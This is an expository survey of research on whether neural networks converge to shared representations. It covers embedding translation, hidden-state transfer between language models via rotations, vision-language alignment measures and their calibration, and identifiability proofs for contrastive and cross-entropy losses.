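Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, and texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. To translate vectors from one embedding model to another, researchers usually run the same texts through both models and fit a map to the resulting pairs of vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) translates vectors without such pairs. Its system, vec2vec, has an adapter for each model, followed by a translator that all the models share. It learns to map the vectors into a common space, where two models' vectors for the same text nearly coincide.

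In one test, vec2vec translated vectors into the space of an embedding model called GTR. The test divided 65,536 texts into batches of 8,192. For 99% of texts, the translated vector was closer to GTR's own vector for that text than to any other in the batch. Without translation, the correct text ranked 4,169th on average, about what guessing would give.

Translated vectors can be fairly similar to the correct ones on average without identifying individual texts, so the choice of score matters. Optimal transport, which matches one cloud of points to another with the smallest total distance between pairs, produced vectors whose cosine with the correct ones averaged 0.70, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec (1 means the same direction). Yet optimal transport ranked the correct text first in almost no cases.

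A method without paired examples relies on the two sets of vectors having related shapes, so its success is strong evidence of shared geometry. However, the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and both models had learned to do the same task.

### Moving one hidden state between language models

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, a report published in November by the Hazy Research group at Stanford University, asked whether one language model can use another's representation in place of its own. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and each layer assigns every token a vector of activations, its hidden state. The experiment moves one such vector from a donor model to a recipient:

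1. Give both models the same facts, such as the capital of France, and keep only those that both recall unaided.
2. Record each model's hidden state at the last token of the subject ("France") for each fact in a training set.
3. Find the rotation and the single scaling factor that map the donor's states onto the recipient's.
4. Give the recipient a prompt about another subject, such as "The capital of Germany is", and replace its hidden state at "Germany" with the donor's mapped state for "France".
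5. Let the recipient's remaining layers run as usual, and count a success if it answers "Paris" instead of "Berlin".

If z is the donor's state, the recipient receives

ẑ = μ<sub>B</sub> + sR(z − μ<sub>A</sub>)

where μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the average states of the donor and the recipient, R is the rotation and s is the ratio of the recipient's overall spread to the donor's. R comes from the Procrustes method by direct calculation, so neither model undergoes further training. R may also include a reflection, and if the models have layers of different widths, it maps between spaces of different dimension.

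Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models (models not further trained as assistants) with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 8,800 facts of 16 kinds. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the donor and recipient layers on a second set, and measured success on subjects that appeared in neither set. The median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). Inserting the recipient's own state for "France" succeeded in a median of 55% of cases, so even a perfect translation could not be expected to reach 100%. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to mismatched facts, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

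This goes beyond geometric similarity because it tests whether the recipient can use what the two models share. Cheng and colleagues fitted the rotation only to match hidden states, whereas a standard stitching layer is trained on the task. The rotation also has to work for subjects that were not in the training set. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable parameters, so a close fit to the training facts alone would mean little.

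Cheng and colleagues also compared the rotation with more flexible maps. Ridge regression, which fits a general linear map while keeping its coefficients small, did significantly better than the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and worse in 11. Much of its disadvantage came from the size of the vectors it produced. With rescaled outputs, it did better in four pairs and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. A small neural network trained as the map did better in one pair and worse in 11. So for this purpose, the models differ by little more than a rotation, although the more flexible maps might do better with more training facts.

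Chaining the rotations also works well. Mapping model A to model C through model B retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of mapping A to C directly, which would be surprising if each pair of models shared only structure specific to that pair. Keeping just 256 principal components in each model retained 74% of the accuracy. The shared structure that matters for these facts therefore occupies a fairly small part of the activation space.

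The interpretation depends on what the transferred state contains. Cheng and colleagues rely on earlier work suggesting that a model's early and middle layers build up a description of the subject, which the later layers use to look up the answer. On this account, the donor's state supplies "France", and the recipient uses its own weights to retrieve "Paris". If the donor's state already carries some information about Paris, the experiment still shows that the recipient can use that information, but it is weaker evidence that the two models retrieve facts in the same way. The experiment also covers only short factual prompts, a small part of what language models do.

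*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) extends the idea to models that were each trained on a single language. The researchers fitted a rotation between hidden states at the ends of news sentences, then applied it unchanged to hidden states in the middle of factual prompts. Moving a state from the English model to the German one produced the intended capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a state from the German model itself. Random vectors produced it in about 50% of cases, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose controls almost always failed. The result is still informative because the two models had not learned from the same sentences. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that a rotation also accounts for most of the difference between nine training runs of the small language model Pythia-70m that differ only in their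 random seed.

### Does transfer improve with size?

These transfer results show high alignment between models of particular sizes, which is not in itself evidence of convergence. Quanta Magazine (2026) draws the same distinction in an overview of the debate, reporting that a growing body of work finds that models can develop similar representations, but only a few studies suggest that similarity grows with capability.

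The results of Cheng and colleagues allow a rough check, because seven of their donors had the same recipient, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Donor | Parameters (billions) | Success with donor's rotated state | Success with recipient's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 2 | 38% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 45% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7 | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 41% | 51% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 46% | 57% |
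| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 35% | 50% |

Success does not rise with the donor's size, and the largest donor has the lowest rate. Dividing each rate by the success rate of the recipient's own state does not produce a trend either. Transfer is not always better within a model family. Qwen2.5-14B reached 37% with Qwen2.5-7B as its recipient, less than most of the unrelated donors reached with Llama.

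This is weak evidence against convergence. The donors differ in training data and design as well as size, and the set of usable facts changes from pair to pair. The recipient also stays at 8 billion parameters, whereas the hypothesis predicts the closest match when both models are large. A better test would apply the design that Morcos and colleagues used for image networks to language models. Researchers would train several models at each of several sizes, keep the data and architecture fixed, and compare only models of equal size.

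## Do vision and language models converge as they grow?

Vision models trained on photographs and language models trained on text learn from different data and usually have different objectives, so comparing them is the most direct test of the platonic representation hypothesis. Four studies have made this comparison with largely the same photographs, captions and models, but their interpretations of the results conflict.

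### Photographs and their captions

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia, each with its caption. They gave the photographs to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they computed mKNN with k = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

The language models had between 560 million and 70 billion parameters. The 17 vision models were transformers of several sizes. They included DINOv2, which learns from photographs alone, and CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions.

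Language models that were better at predicting web text aligned more closely with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP had higher alignment scores than the other vision models, as expected, since it was trained to match images with captions. Its scores fell after further training to classify photographs. The highest alignment score was only 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours.

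Short captions might account for some of the gap, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues tested this with a second collection of photographs, each with a long, detailed description. They used a language model to condense the descriptions to several lengths. Average alignment between vision and language models was higher with longer descriptions. This fits their view that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. It doesn't show how high alignment would go if the descriptions left nothing out.

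### How much similarity would chance produce?

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two such reasons, layer width and the number of layers.

To see the effect of width, suppose that two representations of n inputs consist of unrelated random numbers, with d<sub>x</sub> neurons in one and d<sub>y</sub> in the other. The covariance between any neuron in the first and any neuron in the second is close to zero, but not exactly zero, because n is finite. CKA depends on the sum of the squares of these covariances. If every neuron has a variance of 1, the expected sum is

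d<sub>x</sub>d<sub>y</sub> / (n − 1)

After normalisation, the chance level of CKA is of order d/n, where d is the layer width and n is the number of inputs. For Gaussian noise and two layers of equal width, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. In two families of vision transformers whose members differ only in width, the chance threshold for 1,024 photographs correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two models being compared.

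The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), or 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024, so it does not depend on width.

Adding layers raises the score expected by chance, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores is higher than a typical one. The excess grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

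The paper corrects for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure yields when the inputs don't correspond:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random caption, using the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
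5. Sort all the maxima, including T, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold c.
6. Rescale the original score:

T<sub>cal</sub> = max(0, (T − c) / (1 − c))

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. If the two models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero in at most 5% of cases.

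The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of models, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 photographs and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. The paper proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods.

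The trend in CKA shrank but did not vanish, as the correlation is still 0.45. Huh and colleagues also based their original argument on nearest neighbours rather than CKA, so the weaker CKA trend is only limited evidence against it. Calibration doesn't show what the models share. Shuffling the captions removes every relationship between images and captions, so a calibrated score can be well above zero merely because both models separate buildings from animals.

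### A larger comparison set

Two models can score 0.16 while agreeing only on broad groupings. Suppose both sort the 1,024 pairs into the same 16 groups of 64 but arrange the members of each group in unrelated ways. If an input's ten nearest neighbours always come from its own group, each model's ten are effectively a random draw from the other 63 members, and the expected mKNN is 10/63, or about 0.16.

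In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the original experiment detected only coarse agreement of this kind. In a small set, the closest available match for a photograph may have little to do with it, and both models may pick that same poor match. In a larger set, the two models may find good but different matches. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might show another car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption might name the same make.

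To test this, they kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web. They first removed repeated captions and near-identical images. They mainly compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
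|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which at this size is below one in a million. It is also far higher than the 0.00001 expected if the models agreed only on 16 groups. So the models share some finer structure, at least for some inputs. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They add that most of the matches in their examples from the larger sets were near-duplicates they had failed to remove.

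Comparisons within one modality suggest that the fall in the score is not due to a general difficulty in matching neighbours in a large set. The versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 and 13 billion parameters had the same nearest neighbour in 59% to 62% of cases at every collection size, and a small and a large DINOv2 model did in 35% to 45%. These pairs come from the same families, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model was also much more stable than agreement between images and text. Scores within a modality at most halved, while the score for k = 1 between images and text fell about fiftyfold.

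When k was set to 1% of the collection, or 10,000 neighbours out of a million, alignment stayed about the same at every size. The original score used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that it always measured agreement on broad categories.

The choice of k also affects the evidence for convergence. In the collection of 1 million pairs, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores at k = 10, but the trend reappeared when k was set to 1% of the collection. More capable language models were therefore more similar to DINOv2 in their broad groupings, but not noticeably more similar in their close matches.

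Coarse agreement can still be useful. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched images with language without any paired examples, which could not work if the image and language representations had unrelated geometries. Koepke and colleagues object that these experiments used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have only a hundred categories each, and that the results do not extend to realistic data. The two findings are compatible, since telling a hundred categories apart may require only the coarse structure that the models still share on larger datasets.

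### Many captions for one image

In all these collections, each photograph has one caption, although many other captions could describe it and the same caption could fit many other photographs. Koepke and colleagues tested how this one-to-one pairing affects the scores, using a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption and 11 generated captions per image. They added alternatives on one side of each pair and left the other side unchanged.

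As the number of images per caption rose, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. With more captions per image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA and RSA hardly changed. Adding images per caption lowers mKNN because an image's nearest neighbours become mostly other images with the same caption, whereas a caption's nearest neighbours are still captions of something else. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop reflects a fault in the measure rather than disagreement between the models.

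The same fault may have contributed to the drop at 15 million pairs. Removing captions with identical wording leaves many that describe different photographs in nearly the same way, so the captions may cluster differently from the images. The comparisons within one modality cannot rule this out, because both models receive the same inputs. However, when the researchers replaced the captions of the million Wikipedia images with detailed descriptions averaging almost 500 words, scores were higher overall but still fell as the collection grew, which is some evidence against this explanation.

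### Do newer language models continue the trend?

If the hypothesis is right, language models released after the original study should match vision models even more closely than earlier ones did. Koepke and colleagues checked this with the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10. They fitted a straight line relating score on a benchmark to alignment with DINOv2 for the 19 language models in the original study, then tested how well it predicted the alignment of 36 newer models.

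The measure of fit, R², is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average alignment of the recent models, and negative if they are worse than that.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
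| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, the recent models that score higher than the best original one do not align more closely with DINOv2. This also holds for recent models that were not further trained as assistants or reasoners, so such training does not explain the result. With calibrated CKA or RSA instead of mKNN, R² for the recent models is negative on all six benchmarks.

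A negative R² shows that the old line no longer fits, which could also happen if alignment were still rising but more slowly. Flexible curves fitted to the CKA and RSA scores of all 55 models do level off, which supports the stronger claim that alignment has stopped rising. But the choice of benchmark matters, because a model can get better at arithmetic without representing captions any differently. The ability to predict text, which Huh and colleagues used in their main analysis, still partly predicts mKNN.

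Another limitation is that the recent language models were all compared with the same four DINOv2 models, and a vision model that no longer improves could itself limit alignment. Alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the hypothesis concerns what happens when both the vision and language models improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found a pattern consistent with such a limit in video, where alignment rose with language ability for the two larger versions of the video model VideoMAE but not for the two smaller ones.

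### How close could images and text get?

Even two good vision models do not agree perfectly, so Koepke and colleagues used agreement within one modality, rather than a score of 1, as the ceiling for agreement between a vision model and a language model. They took photographs from ImageNet and had Gemini, a Google model that accepts images, describe each one at several lengths, from under 15 words to more than 1,000. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models.

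Longer descriptions raised alignment, as in the experiment by Huh and colleagues, but the gain stopped at between 100 and 250 words. After that, missing information no longer seemed to be the main obstacle. How far the scores remained below the ceiling depended on the measure:

| Measure | Image–text alignment as a share of the ceiling for vision models |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
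| RSA within each category | 77–85% |

CKA comes close because a few directions dominate it. When DINOv2 was compared with OpenLLaMA, the three strongest principal components of each model carried 80% of CKA's total weight. RSA was 0.75 with only these components, and restoring the rest lowered it to 0.55. Between two vision models or two language models, the same procedure lowered RSA by no more than 0.02. Models of the same modality agree on the weaker components, so those components are not just noise.

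Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently, and that they disagree mainly within categories. Their table of ceilings only partly fits this conclusion. The order of distances within a category is the finest structure they measured, yet it comes closer to its ceiling than the order of distances over the whole set. It may be more accurate to say that image and text representations agree fairly well on how categories relate and on how the members of one category relate, but much less on how distances within categories compare with distances between them.

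Averages over a whole collection also hide differences between photographs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, looked for the photographs on which vision models agree. They rotated the representations of the 1,024 Wikipedia photographs from four large, differently trained vision transformers to fit a common average as closely as possible. A photograph's dispersion is the average distance between its position in each model and its position in the common average.

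Photographs with low dispersion aligned up to twice as well with their captions as photographs with high dispersion. The alignment measure was a form of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. Removing the quarter of photographs with the highest dispersion raised alignment for all four vision models and all 12 language models, and removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it.

Dispersion among any three of the four vision models also predicted how far the fourth would be from their average, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Some photographs therefore seem to produce more similar representations than others, and this does not seem to depend on CLIP, even though two of the four models were versions of it and had learned from captions. Hosseini and colleagues do not yet know what those photographs have in common. A photograph of a single familiar object may, for example, leave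 less room for different descriptions than a crowded scene. If so, a collection's average score would depend heavily on the kinds of pictures in it.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

The contrast between mKNN and CKA led one study to conclude that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that these measures differ both in scale and in whether the size of distances matters. Either difference could explain why one trend survived calibration and the other mostly did not. The paper separates them with four measures:

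| Scale | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours (mKNN) | The same neighbours, weighted by how well their distances match |
| Global | Shared links of the minimum spanning tree | The same links, weighted by how well their distances match |

The researchers applied these measures to the same 204 pairs of models and 1,024 photographs, with the same calibration. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both unweighted measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

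However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. As long as no two distances are equal, the tree includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. At least half of the 1,023 links in each tree are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so a close correlation with mKNN is partly a result of how the tree is constructed. A stricter test would count only the links that join separate clusters.

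The weighted measures depend on a strictness setting, τ. For each value of τ, the table shows the weight given to a shared link whose two distances differ by 10%, and the average weighted score as a share of the unweighted score.

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
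| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, because each mismatch then lowers them more, and nobody would expect a photograph and a caption to produce distances that match to within 1%. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they grouped together, but this advantage faded once their distances also had to match closely. Local and global scores differed clearly only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still significantly above chance locally, compared with 40.2% globally.

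The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. It also appeared when the researchers replaced straight-line distance with a distance that accounts for how the data spread around each point.

### Four readings of the same numbers

None of the four studies disputes the original finding that, on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, and that the number of shared neighbours rises with language ability among the models Huh and colleagues tested. The studies also agree that exact distances match poorly. They disagree about whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 count as fine detail and how much two models must share to count as converging.

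*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats mKNN with k = 10 as a local measure and CKA as a global one, and concludes that only local structure converges. Koepke and colleagues regard both as measures of the same coarse overlap, because ten neighbours are 1% of a set of only about 1,000 items. Their results on larger collections support this view of mKNN. But after calibration, only mKNN keeps a strong relationship with language ability, which would be odd if the two scores measured the same thing.

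In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, calibrated RSA covers the whole set, yet it still showed a substantial trend with language ability among the 19 original models, with an R² of 0.60 on HellaSwag and 0.69 on Wikitext. For CKA the figures were 0.21 and 0.32. Their version of RSA compares only the order of the distances, not their size. So a global measure can still rise with language ability, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues, provided it does not require the distances themselves to match. That paper used only the small collection, though, so its shared neighbours and links may be just as coarse as those in the original experiment.

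The other disagreement is about whether to judge convergence by the level of the score or by its trend. For Koepke and colleagues, full convergence would require agreement on fine detail, and a score of 0.008 is far from that. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about the trend, so the lack of a trend in the collection of 1 million pairs and the levelling-off in newer language models are stronger evidence against it than a low score. Testing it properly would require improving the vision and language models together and comparing them on a large collection with detailed descriptions.

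The comparisons within one modality may be the most useful result for understanding what fixes a network's structure. The DINOv2 and CLIP vision models have different objectives, yet they agree with each other about close neighbours far more than DINOv2 agrees with any language model tested. They also share a general architecture and receive exactly the same photographs, so training data alone cannot explain the difference. But the difference suggests that the kind of data a network processes influences the fine structure of its representation more than its training objective does.

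## When does an objective provably determine a representation?

Unlike experiments, proofs can cover networks that nobody has trained. Researchers have such proofs for contrastive learning, for networks that predict labels or words, and for JEPAs, a newer family of methods. In each case the loss determines the representation only up to certain transformations, and only if the data meet conditions that real photographs and texts satisfy at best approximately.

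### Contrastive learning and co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues support the platonic representation hypothesis with a derivation about an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each modality maps every event to an observation, such as a picture or a word. The mapping is one-to-one, so each event has exactly one picture and no two events share one.

The network receives pairs of observations and has to decide whether they come from nearby moments (a positive pair) or from moments chosen at random (a negative pair). It bases this decision on the inner product of the two vectors, f(a) · f(b). The derivation has three steps:

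1. The pair (a, b) turns up among the positive pairs with probability P(a, b), which reflects how often a and b occur close together. It turns up among the negative pairs with probability P(a)P(b), because the two draws are independent.
2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair is positive are proportional to P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)).
3. The loss is lowest when the inner product equals the logarithm of this ratio, up to an offset:

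f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if less often. The offset c must be the same for every pair, because swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI.

Suppose the world has four equally common events: sea, boat, road and bus. Out of 32 pairs of nearby moments, the numbers of each combination are:

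| | Sea | Boat | Road | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the events were independent, each cell would hold 2 pairs. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is therefore 1 for an event with itself, 0 for sea and boat, and −1 for sea and bus. Adding an offset of 1 gives inner products of 2, 1 and 0. Four vectors of equal length have these inner products. Sea and boat are 60° apart, as are road and bus, and sea and boat are each perpendicular to both road and bus.

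Suppose one network is trained only on pictures of these events and another only on words for them. Replacing each event with its picture or its word relabels the rows and columns of the table but changes none of the counts. The PMI values are therefore the same for both networks, and their kernels can differ only by a constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA is 1.

This argument fails if the observations lose information. If the text uses the word "water" for both the sea and the boat, the language network has to give the two events the same vector, while the vision network still keeps them 60° apart, so no rotation can make the two representations match. Huh and colleagues accept that their derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. For other observations, they offer only a conjecture.

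The derivation also covers only certain contrastive losses, and Huh and colleagues offer PMI as one candidate for what networks converge to, not as an established answer. Even within contrastive learning, the loss alone does not determine the kernel. The kernel also depends on which moments researchers treat as nearby, because a longer window would change the counts in the table.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data about colour. Earlier research had found that language models place colour words closer together when people find the colours more similar, and that larger models do this better. Huh and colleagues reproduced the basic result with one contrastive and one predictive language model. They then built a colour representation from images alone, using the PMI of colours that occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs. All three representations roughly resembled CIELAB, a colour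 space designed to match human perception.

So co-occurrence in pictures and co-occurrence in text can lead to similar representations, as the derivation predicts. But colour is a favourable case, because it has only a few dimensions and both photographs and words convey it directly. Huh and colleagues themselves give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that is easy to write but hard to show in a picture.

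### Equal predictions fix the last layer up to a linear map

Most classifiers and language models are not contrastive learners. They assign a probability to each possible output y given an input x, and many of them do so in the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer and g(y) is a vector the network learns for each output. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that this form also covers BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and some methods that learn from unlabelled images. The paper proves that if two such networks make the same predictions, their last hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear map.

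To prove this, let f and g belong to one network and f\* and g\* to the other, and let M be the number of neurons in each network's last hidden layer.

1. Take two outputs, a and b. In the ratio p(a|x) / p(b|x), the sum in the denominator cancels. The logarithm of the ratio is f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).
2. Both networks give the same ratio, so f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f\*(x) · (g\*(a) − g\*(b)).
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs. Put the M differences from the first network into the columns of a matrix L, and those from the second into L\*. Then L<sup>T</sup>f(x) = L\*<sup>T</sup>f\*(x), where T means that rows and columns change places.
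4. If L and L\* are invertible, f(x) = A f\*(x), where A = (L<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>L\*<sup>T</sup>. The matrix A does not depend on x, so one linear map relates the two representations for all inputs.

Step 4 requires M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors point in independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. For example, if a network has two neurons in its last hidden layer but only two classes, its predictions depend on a single weighted sum of the two neurons. Activations can vary in the perpendicular direction without affecting any prediction, so two networks can make the same predictions and still differ in that direction.

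The condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, where M is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. Language models meet this requirement easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in that layer. A ten-class image classifier can meet it only if the layer has at most nine neurons.

The theorem assumes that two networks make equal predictions, and the training objective can produce that equality. These networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct output, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. With unlimited data and perfect training, two sufficiently flexible networks would therefore predict the same probabilities, and their last hidden layers would be the same up to a linear map.

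Roeder and colleagues tested how close real training comes to this. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two neurons in the last hidden layer, CCA between two networks rose almost to its maximum. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to identify the lower part of a photograph from the upper part. Linear similarity increased during training, with more data, and with more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last hidden layers were much more similar than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer. However, the four models have different widths, so no invertible matrix can relate their last hidden layers exactly.

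Two representations that match up to a linear map can still have different distances and neighbours, so the theorem cannot explain why separately trained networks have high mKNN or CKA scores. It also does not predict Cheng and colleagues' finding that a rotation maps between language models about as well as a general linear map does. The theorem covers networks that receive the same inputs and choose among the same outputs, so it does not apply to comparisons between a vision model and a language model.

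### Recovering the variables behind the data

Two networks could match each other without reflecting the world. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, go further and relate the learned representation to the variables that generated the data. They make these assumptions:

- every input comes from a vector z of hidden (latent) variables, such as an object's position and colour, and z lies on a sphere;
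- each class c has a central vector v<sub>c</sub>, and the class's inputs cluster around it with a density proportional to exp(κ v<sub>c</sub> · z), where a larger κ makes the cluster tighter;
- the classes are numerous and spread out;
- different values of z never produce the same input.

Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy recovers z up to a linear map.

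Roeder and colleagues' argument helps explain why. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c as exp(κ v<sub>c</sub> · z) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. This has the same form as the network's predictions, with z in place of f(x). The latent variables therefore behave like the last hidden layer of a perfect network, and any other perfect network has to match them up to a linear map.

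The result is stronger than that of Roeder and colleagues because it assumes more about the data. Reizinger and colleagues found that their theory held in simulations built to satisfy its assumptions. For networks trained on ImageNet, whose true latent variables are unknown, they could only show that a linear readout can extract rough proxies for those variables.

A small change to the network can also change how precisely the representation is determined. Reizinger and colleagues first proved their result for DIET, a method that treats every training image as its own class. If the class vectors must have length one but the representation can have any length, DIET recovers the latent variables up to a rotation and a single scaling factor. If neither has a fixed length, it recovers them only up to a linear map.

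### Nearly equal predictions guarantee much less

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can come very close to it without having nearly matching representations.

For example, suppose two networks each have two neurons in the last hidden layer and sort pictures into four classes. The class vectors g(y) have equal length and point north, east, south and west. The vector f(x) for each picture has length one and points in the same direction as the vector for its class.

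| Direction | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | Cat | Cat |
| East | Dog | Car |
| South | Car | Dog |
| West | Bus | Bus |

If the class vectors have length 3, both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.91. If they have length 12, the probability is 0.99999, so both networks have almost zero loss and make almost the same predictions. Yet no linear map relates their representations. The vectors for a cat and a car add up to zero in network 1, and every linear map would preserve this, but in network 2 the two vectors are at right angles, so their sum is not zero.

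The two networks assign different probabilities to very unlikely answers. With class vectors of length 12, network 1 makes "dog" about 160,000 times more likely than "car" for a picture of a cat, and network 2 does the opposite. This difference barely affects the loss, because both probabilities are tiny. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the logarithms of such ratios, so these differences are enough to make its conclusion fail.

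Nielsen and colleagues prove that this construction works in general. They measure the difference between two networks' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. In their simulation, the divergence almost vanished as the class vectors grew longer, but the representations remained almost completely uncorrelated:

| Length of class vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
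|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They observed a similar pattern in trained networks. Two classifiers with two neurons in the last hidden layer learned CIFAR-10 about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the networks' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows only that similar accuracy does not imply similar representations, a weaker claim than the theorem's. Having only two neurons also all but forces the ten classes into a circle, where their order can easily differ between networks.

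Comparing logarithms of probabilities instead does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance of this kind and prove that if it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the layer and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. On simulated data, wider networks were closer in this distance and had more similar representations, although the task and the loss were the same. This suggests that similarity depends partly on the network's size, not on the loss alone.

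### Two views of one scene

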